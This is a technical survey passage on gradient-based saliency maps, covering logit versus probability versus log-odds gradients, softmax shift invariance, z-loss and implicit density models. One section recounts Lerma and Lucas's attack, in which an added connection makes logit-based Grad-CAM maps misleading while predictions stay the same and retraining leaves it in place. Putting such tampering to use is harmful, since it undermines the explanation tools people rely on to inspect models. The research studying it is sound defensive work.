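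Cai tested the three scores with Grad-CAM on ResNet-18, using the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. When Cai gave the network only the parts of each image that the map highlighted, the probability of the predicted class fell by an average of 18.7 per cent with ReST, 30.2 per cent with the logit and 32.6 per cent with the probability. ReST also did best when Cai deleted the highlighted parts, where a larger fall is better. But the ReST maps were brighter, with an average intensity of about 39 per cent against 28 or 29 per cent for the others. A brighter map keeps more of the image in the first test and removes more in the second, which may explain part of the improvement. On a combined measure that penalises large maps, ReST scored slightly below the logit.

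The best evidence for log-odds comes from gradients with respect to a model's weights. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) study how to find the training documents that led a language model to a particular answer. Many methods do this by comparing the loss-gradient of the answer with the loss-gradient of each document. The relation between the loss and the log-odds doesn't depend on what the gradient is taken with respect to, because it concerns only the last step, from the logits to the loss.

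Yu and colleagues call 1 - p_i the confidence factor. They prove that the log-odds gradient with respect to the logits has a length between 1 and about 1.41, whatever the value of p_i. The loss-gradient's length is this length times 1 - p_i. These bounds don't apply to gradients with respect to weights or pixels, because changing a weight or pixel may barely change the logits.

To test the effect, they trained a language model on invented facts, such as made-up functions that always return the same value, so that they knew which documents had taught each fact. A document's gradient is an average over its tokens. Once the model has learned a fact, it may predict with high confidence the tokens that state it, and the loss then gives those tokens hardly any weight in the average. In one case, the invented facts were rules for sending objects to one of two queues. A relevant document ranked 1,499th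 out of 1,500 when scored with the loss, but 12th when scored with the log-odds. Its highest-scoring tokens were the names of objects under the loss and the words that gave the outcome under the log-odds.

A harder test used 50 documents for each fact and many irrelevant ones that imitated the question. A simple comparison of loss-gradients recovered 1 per cent of the right documents, and using log-odds instead of the loss raised this to 35 per cent. Keeping the loss but averaging only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens gave 30 per cent, and making both changes gave 100 per cent. The confidence factor therefore caused only part of the problem, and the rest came from averaging in many irrelevant tokens, which obscured the useful ones.

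An established method called TRAK allows a more direct test of the factor. TRAK uses log-odds gradients, then multiplies each document's score by 1 minus the average probability of its tokens to bring the result closer to the loss. Yu and colleagues removed that multiplication and compared the two versions on a separate benchmark, by deleting the documents each version ranked highest and retraining the model. Accuracy fell by 40 per cent with the modified version and 8 per cent with the original, so the modified version had found documents that mattered much more.

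These experiments did not involve saliency maps, and for a single input, using the log-odds would change only the gradient's scale. If log-odds help in saliency work, the benefit should appear when gradients are averaged over noisy copies, points on a path or whole data sets, where the confidence factor would otherwise determine how much each input counts.

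## Why can logit-gradients change when the predictions do not?

Logit-gradients can change while the predictions stay the same because softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. In the three-pixel example, pixel A affects every logit equally, so it could be the brightest pixel in the cat's logit map without affecting any probability. Srinivas and Fleuret show more generally that adding the same function of the input to every logit can change the logit maps without changing any prediction.

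### The observation and its proof

Take a classifier with logits f_i(x) and any function g(x) that returns one number for each input. Build a second classifier by adding g to every logit of the first. Its probability for class i is

exp(f_i + g) / sum over j of exp(f_j + g) = exp(g) · exp(f_i) / (exp(g) · sum over j of exp(f_j)) = p_i

because exp(g) cancels. The cancellation happens at every input, so the two classifiers have identical probabilities and losses everywhere, and functions that agree everywhere have the same gradients. The loss-gradients and probability-gradients therefore match too. The logit-gradients do not, because the new one is

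grad f_i + grad g

The shared term g changes the maps only if it varies with the input, because the gradient of a constant is zero.

Suppose g has the gradient (-3, 0, 5) in the three-pixel example:

| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's logit-gradient before adding g | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat's logit-gradient after adding g | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Probability-weighted average of all three classes after adding g | 0 | 0.665 | 5.245 |
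| Minus the cat's loss-gradient, before and after | 0 | 0.335 | -0.245 |

In the cat's logit map, pixel C has gone from black to brightest and now accounts for most of the map's brightness, while A has gone from brightest to black. Raising C by 0.1 now increases the cat's logit by 0.5 but the dog's by 0.6, so the cat's probability still falls from 0.665 to 0.649.

A suitable choice of g can give one class any logit map. For instance, setting g = -f_i makes the logit of class i zero for every input, so its map is blank, yet the classifier recognises that class exactly as well as before. Because the same g is added to every class's logit, the difference between two classes' logit-gradients never changes.

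Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". This is right if the map is supposed to explain the probabilities, since two classifiers with identical predictions can have quite different logit maps. But the logit map of a particular trained network is not necessarily arbitrary, because that network has only one set of logits, and training may have kept their shared part small.

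### An altered image classifier

In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) tested the observation by adding one connection to a VGG19 network already trained on ImageNet. The connection sums the activations of all channels at the top-left position of the final pooling layer, multiplies the sum by 10, and adds the result to every logit.

They then drew Grad-CAM maps for the original and altered networks, using photographs that included a soccer ball and a dog. With the altered network, the logit-based maps moved to the upper-left corner regardless of class, while the probability-based maps stayed on the object. Lerma and Lucas show only a few pictures and give no measurements over a data set, but the proof shows that the probability-based maps cannot change.

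The bright corner is slightly puzzling. Standard Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradient over all positions, so the added term should raise every channel's weight by about the same amount and brighten whichever regions have strong activations overall. One would expect a bright corner from HiResCAM, which skips the averaging. Lerma and Lucas do not discuss this, but it doesn't affect their main point, because the added term distorts the logit-based map under either formula.

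Further training would not remove the added connection. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits sum to zero, so the derivative with respect to a term added equally to every logit is also zero, and training would update the weights of the original and modified networks identically. Lerma and Lucas point out that someone with access to a model repository could make such a change to undermine confidence in a model, and that users would struggle to notice because the outputs stay the same. Earlier attacks on saliency maps had to alter the inputs or fine-tune the model.

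Lerma and Lucas also distinguish this case from a classifier that recognises horses by a watermark in the photographs. A map that highlights the watermark reveals a real fault in the classifier, but the bright corner in the altered VGG19's map gives no information about how the network distinguishes a ball from a dog.

### Class activation maps

The same distortion can occur without an extra connection. *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) studies class activation mapping (CAM), which Grad-CAM generalises. CAM needs a network that averages each of its last feature maps to a single number and then computes the logits from these averages with a linear layer. The heatmap for a class is the sum of the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight in that class's logit.

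Suppose we add 2 to every class's weight for one feature map. All the logits rise by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same, but every class's heatmap gains twice that feature map. Oh and Noh call this an additive logit shift. They also describe sign collapse, in which subtracting a large number from the weights turns positive ones negative, so that highlighted regions vanish. Both problems are possible because adding g to every logit leaves the predictions unchanged, whether g is positive, as in the shift, or negative, as in the collapse.

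To fix this, they train a second output branch. They copy the structure of the classification layers, freeze the original network, and train the copy to answer a separate yes-or-no question for each class. A sigmoid, which is an S-shaped function, turns each new logit into a probability independently of the other classes. Adding a constant to all the new logits would change these probabilities, so training now constrains the part that the logits share. The original branch still picks the class, and the new branch produces the heatmap using only its positive weights.

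To evaluate the maps, Oh and Noh multiplied each photograph by its heatmap and measured how far the score of the predicted class fell. For VGG-16 on a data set of car models, the average fall shrank from 56.1 to 10.0 per cent with Grad-CAM but grew from 31.5 to 43.6 per cent with plain CAM. Grad-CAM's accuracy at locating objects in ImageNet photographs rose from 37.0 to 44.7 per cent on VGG-16 but fell from 41.1 to 40.3 per cent on ResNet-50.

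A more basic problem with this remedy is that the new branch is a different classifier, even though it uses the same features. Its heatmap explains the branch's own yes-or-no answer, not the softmax prediction the user wanted to understand. The branch also treats each class separately, so a region that supports both "cat" and "dog" can be bright in both maps.

### What training does to the shared part

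Defenders of logit maps can reply that nobody adds an arbitrary g to a network in ordinary use, and that training determines the shared part. For a network with a plain linear last layer, a short derivation shows how. Let h be the vector of activations that enters the last layer, and let w_i be the weight vector for class i, so that

f_i = w_i · h

ignoring the constant terms. The average of all the logits is then w̄ · h, where w̄ is the average of the weight vectors. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to w_i is

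(p_i - y_i) h

where y_i is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The probabilities add up to 1 and so do the targets, so these gradients sum to zero over the classes. A step of gradient descent therefore moves the individual weight vectors but leaves their average exactly where it was.

*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) publishes this derivation for language models and shows that it also holds for gradient descent with momentum. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) had already reached the same conclusion for training in infinitely small steps, using a more general theory. It proves that for each of certain symmetries of a network's loss, training conserves a corresponding quantity. One such symmetry is that adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax's output unchanged, and the corresponding conserved quantity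 is the sum of the weights that feed the softmax.

The average usually starts small. If the weight vectors of 1,000 classes begin as independent random vectors centred on zero, their average is only about 3 per cent as long as a typical one. Weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, then shrinks it further. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, the zero-sum gradients drop out of the average and leave

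new w̄ = (1 - ηλ) · old w̄

With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, for example, w̄ falls to about 37 per cent of its starting length after 100,000 steps. A result in Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026), *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, is consistent with this. Among last layers that differ only by multiples of w̄ and so make the same predictions, the one with w̄ = 0 has the smallest weights, so a penalty on large weights favours it.

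In a network trained this way, each raw logit is close to its **centred logit**, the logit minus the average of all the logits at the same input. The bird-species maps that Eriksson and colleagues made with equal weights fit this. They are centred-logit maps, apart from a constant factor, and they barely differed from the plain logit maps, so the average must have contributed little to the plain maps.

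The reply therefore has some merit for image classifiers. But a logit map doesn't explain the probabilities, because the centred logit compares a class with all its competitors equally, however improbable they are. The reply also depends on the training method, and most language models are trained differently.

### Language models, Adam and z-loss

Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. It takes larger steps for weights whose gradients have been small, such as those belonging to rare tokens. Because of this rescaling, the steps do not sum to zero across the tokens even though the gradients do, so w̄ can drift.

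Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured this drift in models with 125 to 760 million parameters. After training with Adam, the average of the token vectors was 63 to 82 per cent as long as a typical one. When they modified Adam so that all token vectors shared the same step-size adjustment, the figure dropped to between 1 and 3 per cent. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, also tested the explanation, by replacing Adam with gradient descent with momentum in the last layer only. The overall size of the logits then stayed nearly flat instead of growing throughout training.

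Nothing in the cross-entropy loss opposes the drift. Chen and colleagues show that, in exact arithmetic and without weight decay, removing w̄ would change neither the predictions nor the gradients that train the rest of the model. But computers round numbers, and they round large ones more coarsely. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) repeats an example with eleven logits, one equal to 128.5 and ten equal to 128. The first class should have a probability of 0.142, but if rounding turns 128.5 into 128, it gets 0.091. Errors like this can ruin a long training run, so developers have a reason to control the shared part.

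A common way to do this is the **z-loss**, which adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ · (LSE)²

The coefficient λ is typically 0.0001. Adding a number a to every logit also adds a to the log-sum-exp (LSE), so the shift can change the z-loss even though it leaves the cross-entropy unchanged. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (Kim, 2026) studies a version that pushes the LSE towards a chosen constant instead of zero. When Kim trained GPT-2 for another 4,800 steps with this penalty, a measure of the LSE's most extreme values was 22, compared with 247 without it. The model's ability to predict text barely changed.

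The z-loss does not centre the logits. If the LSE is zero in a model with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the average logit must be -10.8 or lower. The penalty fixes the shared part in a different way, which has a curious consequence for saliency maps. Since l_i = LSE - f_i, an LSE that was the same for every input would give

grad f_i = -grad l_i

and the logit map would be the loss map with its sign flipped. Actual training only approximates this, because the penalty is weak and a function can stay near a constant while still having a noticeable gradient. Even so, a raw logit map can come close to a centred-logit map in one model and to a loss map in another, purely because of how their developers trained them.

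In some other models, training leaves a large part shared by all the logits. Kim measured the average logit at each position in a collection of Wikipedia text. The 99th percentile of its absolute value was 264 for GPT-2 and 757 for Pythia-160M, but only 8.5 for GPT-2 Large and 2.7 for Pythia-1B. Subtracting the average from every logit left each model's predictions unchanged, as the proof requires.

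*Every Component Is a Lookup* shows that such an offset can reverse an explanation's ranking of tokens. GPT-2's raw logit for the token being explained was around -100. AttnLRP, one of the methods compared in the paper, distributes a starting number over the input tokens so that their scores add up to it. When it started from the raw logit, the scores had a negative total in 99.5 per cent of examples. A perturbation test then compared removing the highest-ranked tokens first with removing them last, and the ranking was in the right order in only 6 per cent of cases, where chance would give 50 per cent. When AttnLRP started from the centred logit instead, it passed the test on 99 per cent of sentences.

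This failure doesn't directly apply to plain gradient maps. AttnLRP distributes the value of the logit, so even a constant offset of -100 affects it, whereas a constant offset adds nothing to a gradient. But GPT-2's offset is unlikely to be constant, because the average logit is w̄ · h and h changes with the text. If w̄ is long, changes in the text can move all the logits together, and a raw logit-gradient will include that movement.

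Engineers sometimes shift the logits after training as well. Kadav and colleagues wanted to store the last layer's weights with 4 bits each, so they looked for a version of the layer that rounding would affect least. For Phi-4-mini, a small language model, they subtracted four times w̄ from every token's weight vector, which reverses the average and makes it three times as long. With the simplest rounding method, this reduced a standard measure of the distance between the original and compressed predictions from 1.23 to 0.35. The shift itself changes no predictions, but it would subtract four times the gradient of the average logit from every logit map. A user who compared maps before and after compression could mistake the effect of the shift for a change in the model's behaviour.

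Some models, such as Gemma 2, limit the size of their logits with an S-shaped function before the softmax. In these models, adding the same amount to every logit after that function leaves the predictions unchanged, but adding it before the function would usually change them.

### Scores that cancel the shared part

Anyone who wants a logit-based map that depends only on the predictions can combine several logits so that g drops out. A weighted sum of logits does this whenever its weights add up to zero, because g then appears multiplied by zero. The same rule applies to weighted sums of logit-gradients. Three scores for "cat" in the three-pixel example meet this condition, and their maps are the same before and after adding g:

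| Score | Weights on the competitors | Gradient at pixels A, B, C | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred logit | Equal | (0, 0.667, -0.333) | What favours "cat" over the average class? |
| Logit difference, cat minus dog | All on the dog | (0, 1, -1) | What favours "cat" over "dog"? |
| Log-odds | 0.731 on the dog, 0.269 on the fox | (0, 1, -0.731) | What favours "cat" over the other classes in proportion to their probabilities? |

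The centred logit is easy to compute, since with a linear last layer it only requires subtracting w̄ from the class's weight vector. It also doesn't require choosing a class to compare against, which is useful when any of 50,000 tokens could come next. Its drawback is that it weights all classes equally, however unlikely they are. Suppose a classifier has 1,000 classes and divides nearly all its probability between "cat" and "dog", and some pixel raises both of these logits by 1 per unit and leaves the others unchanged. The pixel's entry in the centred map for "cat" is 0.998, because the average logit rises by only 0.002. Its entry in the log-odds map is almost zero, because it raises the logit of the only likely alternative by the same amount. The centred map would be better for finding evidence of a furry animal, and the log-odds map for finding out why the classifier chose "cat".

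The logit difference suits explaining why a model favours one token over another, often called a contrastive explanation. It equals log(p_i / p_k), so it depends only on the two tokens' probabilities, and adding the same amount to every logit does not change it. *Every Component Is a Lookup* uses it for sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", which GPT-2 should complete with "Alice". The paper's method traces credit backward from a starting number without using gradients. When that number was Bob's logit minus Alice's, the first mention of Bob received 22 per cent of the total positive credit and the second only 7 per cent. This fits earlier research on GPT-2, which found that the repeated name triggers a mechanism that suppresses it as an answer.

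The answer to a contrastive question depends heavily on the alternative class. Comparing "cat" with "fire engine" would probably highlight the whole animal, while comparing it with "dog" might highlight only the ears and muzzle. Wang and Wang's probability-weighted contrast, which is the log-odds gradient, doesn't require picking a single alternative.

A contrast can also compare groups of classes. For sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1743 to the year 17", *Every Component Is a Lookup* starts from the average logit of the two-digit endings that would give a later year, minus the average logit of those that would not. The weights again add up to zero, and the result concerns whether the model predicts a later year, rather than which one.

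## What do logit-gradients measure, if not the prediction?

A logit-gradient combines what favours a class over its competitors with what raises the logits in general. The loss is the log-sum-exp minus the logit, so rearranging that formula and taking gradients gives

grad f_i = -grad l_i + grad LSE

Minus the loss-gradient depends only on the predictions. The gradient of the LSE is the same whichever class the map explains, so it is a common part of all the logit maps. In the three-pixel example the split looks like this:

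| Class | Logit-gradient | Minus the loss-gradient | Gradient of the LSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (3, 1, 0) | (0, 0.335, -0.245) | (3, 0.665, 0.245) |
| Dog | (3, 0, 1) | (0, -0.665, 0.755) | (3, 0.665, 0.245) |
| Fox | (3, 0, 0) | (0, -0.665, -0.245) | (3, 0.665, 0.245) |

All of pixel A's brightness comes from the common part. Pixel C is black in the cat's logit map because raising it lowers the cat's log-probability and raises the LSE by the same amount. Adding a function g to every logit changes only the last column.

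The common part can still contain a lot of information about one class. The gradient of the LSE is an average of the logit-gradients, weighted by probability, so when one class has a probability near 1, its logit-gradient dominates the average. If the cat's logit is 12 instead of 2, the common part is about (3, 0.99998, 0.00002), which is almost exactly the cat's own logit-gradient. The relative size of the two parts therefore doesn't show how much of a logit map concerns the choice of class.

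### Logits as log-densities

The common part has a natural meaning if the logits describe how likely each image is, as well as which class it belongs to. A probability density gives every possible input a number, which is higher where inputs are more common. Bayes' rule relates the density of inputs within a class, p(x | i), to the probability of the class given the input, p(i | x):

log p(x | i) = log p(i | x) + log p(x) - log p(i)

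Now suppose that exp(f_i(x)) is proportional to p(x, i), the joint density of drawing input x together with class i:

p(x, i) = exp(f_i(x)) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the total probability 1. Summing p(x, i) over the classes gives p(x) = exp(LSE) / Z, and dividing p(x, i) by p(x) gives the ordinary softmax. This defines the classifier's **implicit density model**. Z and p(i) don't depend on x, so they disappear from the gradients, and the split of the logit-gradient becomes Bayes' rule in gradient form.

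| Gradient | In the density reading | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| grad f_i | grad log p(x given i) | Changes that make the image more typical of class i |
| -grad l_i | grad log p(i given x) | Changes that make class i more probable for this image |
| grad LSE | grad log p(x) | Changes that make the image more typical of all images |

A pixel could therefore be bright in the cat's logit map because changing it would make the photograph more typical, even if the change would not help distinguish a cat from a dog.

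The reading requires Z to be finite. Z is the sum of exp(f_i(x)) over every class and every possible input, so it is finite if the pixel values have a fixed range and the logits are continuous. It can be infinite if the inputs are unbounded. In the three-pixel example the logits are linear, so exp(3A) grows without limit as A increases, and the total is infinite and can't be scaled to 1. Subtracting λ‖x‖² from each logit, as Simonyan and colleagues did when they generated images, would fix this, because a square eventually outgrows any linear function.

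The idea is about as old as the softmax in neural networks. Bridle (1990), in *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks*, observed that if a network's outputs are the likelihoods of an input under each class, dividing them by their sum gives the class probabilities, provided the classes are equally common. In one of his classifiers, each class j has a centre m_j and the logit

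-‖x - m_j‖²

which is the log-density of a round cluster around m_j, apart from constants. Its gradient, 2(m_j - x), is an arrow from the input to the centre of the class.

Bridle trained this classifier on a ten-class problem built from measurements of speech. Training moved the centres away from the averages of the data, where a density model would have put them, and accuracy on new data rose from 68 to 78 per cent. So even logits designed as log-densities can fit the data worse after training for classification. The logit-gradient then points to the new centre, which may not be a typical example of the class.

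Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, extended the reading to any softmax classifier. Adding the same amount to every logit at one input changes log p(x) but not the class probabilities, and they used this freedom to train a density. Their joint energy-based models (JEMs) are trained on the cross-entropy loss plus a term that raises the LSE at real images and lowers it at images the network generates. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a JEM reached 92.9 per cent accuracy, against 93.6 per cent for the same architecture trained only to classify. It also generated images that scored about as well as those of some dedicated generators. They write that every standard classifier contains a hidden generative model, but an ordinary classifier gets no training that would make this model fit the data.

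### Score matching on CIFAR-100

Srinivas and Fleuret proved that logit-gradients can be arbitrary, yet the maps of ordinary networks often show recognisable objects. They hypothesised that the maps look structured because the implicit density model resembles the real distribution of images in each class. If so, improving the resemblance should improve the maps, and damaging it should make them worse.

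To improve the resemblance they used score matching, a method that Aapo Hyvärinen published in 2005. Statisticians call the gradient of a log-density with respect to the input its score, and score matching trains a model so that its score agrees with that of the real data. Nobody knows the real score, but Hyvärinen proved that minimising the average squared difference is the same as minimising the average of

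trace(∇²f_i) + ½‖grad f_i‖²

over the data, if f_i is the log-density apart from a constant. The trace is the sum of the logit's second derivatives, one for each pixel. The whole expression is low when the logit is nearly flat at a real image and falls away around it. In effect, score matching puts each training image near the top of a hill.

Computing the trace exactly is too slow for a large network. Srinivas and Fleuret estimated it by adding a little noise v to the image and averaging

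(2/σ²) · (f_i(x + v) - f_i(x))

where σ is the size of the noise. This needs only one more forward pass. If noise lowers the logit on average, the trace is negative. Left alone, training drove the trace towards minus infinity, which corresponds to an infinitely thin spike of density at each training image, so they added a penalty on its square.

They trained four versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes: a baseline, one with score-matching, one with "anti-score-matching", which increases the trace up to a limit, and one with gradient-norm regularisation, which only penalises large logit-gradients. To examine the implicit densities, they generated images by starting from random inputs and using gradient ascent to increase a class's logit. The GAN-test score is the percentage of these images that a separately trained classifier assigns to the intended class.

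| Network | Accuracy (%) | GAN-test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 78.01 | 59.47 |
| Score matching | 72.20 | 72.75 |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87 | 16.40 |
| Gradient-norm regularisation | 76.60 | 80.07 |

Score matching improved the generated images and anti-score-matching ruined them, as intended. But gradient-norm regularisation, which isn't designed to model a density, did better than score matching and reduced accuracy less. Srinivas and Fleuret called this surprising and left it unexplained.

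The ranking partly depends on the settings. Of 20 combinations of strengths for score matching and its stabilising penalty, thirteen beat the baseline on the GAN-test, and the best scored 85.64 per cent with an accuracy of 75.37 per cent. Others did badly, including one that scored only 40.72 per cent with an accuracy of 71.37 per cent. Comparing the best of 20 settings with a single gradient-norm network isn't fair, so the results don't establish which method models a density better.

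To evaluate the saliency maps, they replaced the pixels each map ranked lowest with the image's average pixel value and recorded how often the network still classified the image correctly. The score-matched and gradient-norm networks did best with their own maps, and the anti-score-matched network did worst. But a network that is robust to noise might also be robust to replaced pixels, whatever the quality of its map.

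They therefore ran a second test in which the baseline network classified all the altered images, and the four networks supplied only the pixel rankings. Rankings from the score-matched and gradient-norm networks preserved the baseline's accuracy better than the baseline's own ranking did. They found similar trends on CIFAR-10.

This removes the effect of robustness, but it makes the result harder to interpret as an explanation of the baseline, because a different network's gradients contain no direct information about what the baseline uses. The regularised networks' gradients may have done well by marking the object more cleanly, since any competent classifier should still recognise a photograph that has lost only background. The experiment shows that these networks rank pixels more usefully, but not that their maps reveal how the baseline makes its predictions.

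A simpler explanation is that the smoothness of the logit may affect the maps, with the density model improving as a side effect. Anti-score-matching makes the logit curve sharply, so its gradient can change a great deal between two nearly identical images, and we would expect a noisy map. Gradient-norm regularisation makes the logit change less around real images. A test of the density hypothesis would have to change the density while keeping the smoothness the same.

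### Perturbation tests that use logits

The density reading also changes the meaning of a perturbation test. Suppose an experimenter alters an image from x to x + v and records the change in the logit. Under the density reading,

f_i(x + v) - f_i(x) = log [p(x + v | i) / p(x | i)]

so the test measures how much less typical of the class the altered image is. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend measuring the change in probability or in accuracy instead.

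To see the difference in the three-pixel example, suppose each pixel is 0.1 at the input where the logits are 2, 1 and 0, and deleting a pixel sets it to 0.

| Deleted pixel | Change in the cat's logit | Change in the cat's probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | -0.3 | 0 |
| B | -0.1 | -0.023 |
| C | 0 | +0.016 |

A test based on the logit gives a higher score to a map that ranks A first. Deleting A makes the image about 26 per cent less likely under the implicit density model of cats, but the network classifies it exactly as before. Testing a logit map by deleting features and measuring the change in the logit can therefore confirm a ranking that has little to do with the prediction.

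Adding g to every logit can change the result of a logit-based test without changing any prediction. That is enough reason to measure something other than logits, whether or not one accepts the density reading. Accuracy changes only when another class overtakes the correct one, whereas probabilities can show smaller effects.

### Does an ordinary classifier contain a density model?

The density reading depends on the particular logits a classifier uses, not only on its predictions. Adding g(x) to every logit leaves the predictions unchanged but multiplies the implied density at x by exp(g(x)), apart from a change in Z. If g = -LSE, each logit becomes a log-probability and all images have the same implied density. We therefore can't use the predictions to determine which density the classifier "really" contains. Training with cross-entropy doesn't favor a good density either, because the loss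 stays the same when all the logits shift by the same amount, as *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) also notes in its analysis of language-model training.

The density has an even more limited meaning in a network whose logits average zero at every input. Image classifiers trained by gradient descent with weight decay can come close to this. Since f_j = log p_j + LSE, averaging over the C classes then gives

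LSE = -(1/C) · sum over j of log p_j

The implied density depends only on the predictions. It is lowest where the model gives every class the same probability, and it rises as the probabilities become more uneven. Such a network cannot give random noise a low density under every class, because lowering some logits raises others. Its p(x) measures how decisive the prediction is, so it would match the distribution of real images only if the decisive predictions happened to be on realistic images.

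Measurements also suggest that the logits of ordinary networks do not define a good density model. Srinivas and Fleuret compared exp(f_i) at real images and at the same images with random noise added. Their baseline network assigned higher density to the noisy images. They conjecture that ordinary training still aligns the density with the data to some extent, perhaps because stochastic gradient descent favours small gradients. They acknowledge they have not explained why it would.

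The baseline's GAN-test score of 59.47 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for random guessing among 100 classes, is weak support for them, because none of the generated images looked realistic and patterns that fool one network often fool another. The appearance of such images also depends heavily on the method used to generate them. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, obtained natural-looking pictures from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, without training it further. They optimised each picture at many resolutions at once, from 1×1 to 224×224 pixels, whereas ordinary optimisation produced adversarial patterns. They take this as evidence that the model contains generative knowledge, but some of the realism may come from the method, which guides the optimisation towards the mix of coarse and fine detail found in natural images.

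Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, looked at the two parts separately. They call -f_i the energy of an image with its label and -LSE the energy of the image alone. As in energy-based models, lower energy means higher density. During adversarial training on CIFAR-10, each update lowered the energy of the altered images with their labels, but the change in the energy of the images alone fluctuated around zero. They concluded that classification does not optimise the energy of the images alone well.

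They then generated pictures of ships from an adversarially trained network and found that following the logit-gradient gave better pictures than following the loss-gradient downhill. They suggest that dropping the LSE removes noise unrelated to the label. Another possibility is that the common part, which the logit-gradient includes and the loss-gradient subtracts, contains useful information about realistic images. The confidence factor could also explain the improvement, because the loss-gradient fades once the network is confident in the ship label, while the logit-gradient continues to change the picture. The evidence is a small set of pictures, which can't distinguish between these explanations.

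Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues shows that logit-gradients can be closely connected with predictions. They changed each pixel by at most 8/255 to raise the loss, which reduced an ordinary network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.39 to 0.12 per cent. An attack that only lowered the correct class's logit reduced it to 0.11 per cent. On CIFAR-100, the two attacks reduced accuracy to 0.08 and 0.10 per cent respectively. If the logit-gradient had mostly described changes shared by all classes, lowering one logit would often have lowered the others too and left the prediction unchanged. In that network, at least, the logit-gradient contained plenty of information about how to change the predicted class, though the softmax doesn't guarantee this.

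A classifier can learn a well-defined density if someone gives it a suitable task. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) adds an extra class consisting of artificial noise. For an ideal classifier trained on this task,

f_i - f_noise = log p(x | i) - log p_noise(x) + constant

The experimenter chooses the noise, so its density is known. If the noise is spread evenly over the possible inputs, the gradient of this logit difference is exactly the gradient of log p(x | i). Adding g to both logits doesn't change the difference. The classifier has to learn p(x | i) because it is now trained to separate real data from noise, although a real network with limited data will only approximate this density.

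Generative work also uses the common part on its own. *Repurposing a Speech Classifier for Guided Diffusion-Based Speech Generation* (2026) describes using the gradient of a classifier's LSE in place of grad log p(x), which a diffusion model needs to turn noise gradually into speech. An earlier method, EGC, trains one classifier with both a generative and a discriminative objective for this purpose. Such training pushes the LSE to follow the density of the data, which cross-entropy alone does not do.

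### Robustness as a rival explanation

Structured gradients might have more to do with what a network ignores than with how well it models the data. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) starts from the idea that realistic images occupy a thin curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. Moving along the surface changes one realistic image into another, for example by turning a cat's head, while moving off it mostly adds noise.

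Suppose an image has only two pixels, and only changes to the first keep it realistic, so the manifold runs along that direction. If the gradient is (3, 1), small random noise changes the output by an amount whose average square is proportional to 3² + 1² = 10, and the second pixel contributes 1 of that 10. The network is then fairly robust to off-manifold noise, and its gradient points mostly along the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues prove that, for small noise, the off-manifold share of the network's sensitivity equals the off-manifold share of its squared gradient. If a network does not respond to unrealistic changes, its gradients must therefore look like realistic changes.

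Their account also covers which realistic features appear. They divide an image into a signal, which helps to identify the class, and a distractor, such as a background independent of the class. They prove that the gradient of an ideal classifier lies entirely in the signal. The density reading predicts that logit-gradients also reflect the distractor, because a typical photograph of a cat has a plausible background as well as a cat.

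The two accounts concern different gradients, though. The classifier in their theory outputs probabilities, so adding the same g to all its logits would not affect the result. An explanation of structured probability-gradients therefore doesn't automatically explain structured logit-gradients, which may contain any term shared across classes.

Srinivas and colleagues tested the idea by training ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods for improving robustness, each at many strengths. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to estimate which changes to an image were realistic. With little regularisation, the networks were more sensitive to unrealistic changes than to realistic ones. Stronger regularisation first reduced the sensitivity to unrealistic changes and left the sensitivity to realistic ones roughly constant. Beyond a certain point,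 both sensitivities fell and accuracy dropped steeply.

They compared the gradients with grad log p(x | i) from a separate diffusion model, using a measure of visual similarity that tracks human judgement. The similarity peaked at intermediate strengths, where the networks were accurate but insensitive to unrealistic changes. In another test, they added an irrelevant letter "A" to handwritten digits. An ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network.

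These results suggest why gradient-norm regularisation did so well in the earlier experiment. The penalty shrinks the gradient in every direction, but the network must stay somewhat sensitive to realistic changes to tell the classes apart. It doesn't need sensitivity to unrealistic changes, so the penalty removes that most easily. Srinivas and colleagues argue for this explanation but don't rigorously prove that robust training must work this way.

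Random noise can have a similar effect. Zhu and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on noisy images and then used the classifiers to generate pictures. With weak noise the objects were hard to recognise, with medium noise the shape of a ship became visible, and with strong noise cars, birds and ships were recognisable. They explain this by saying that training lowers the energy of noisy images near the real ones. The result also fits the robustness account equally well, since the networks learned to ignore noise.

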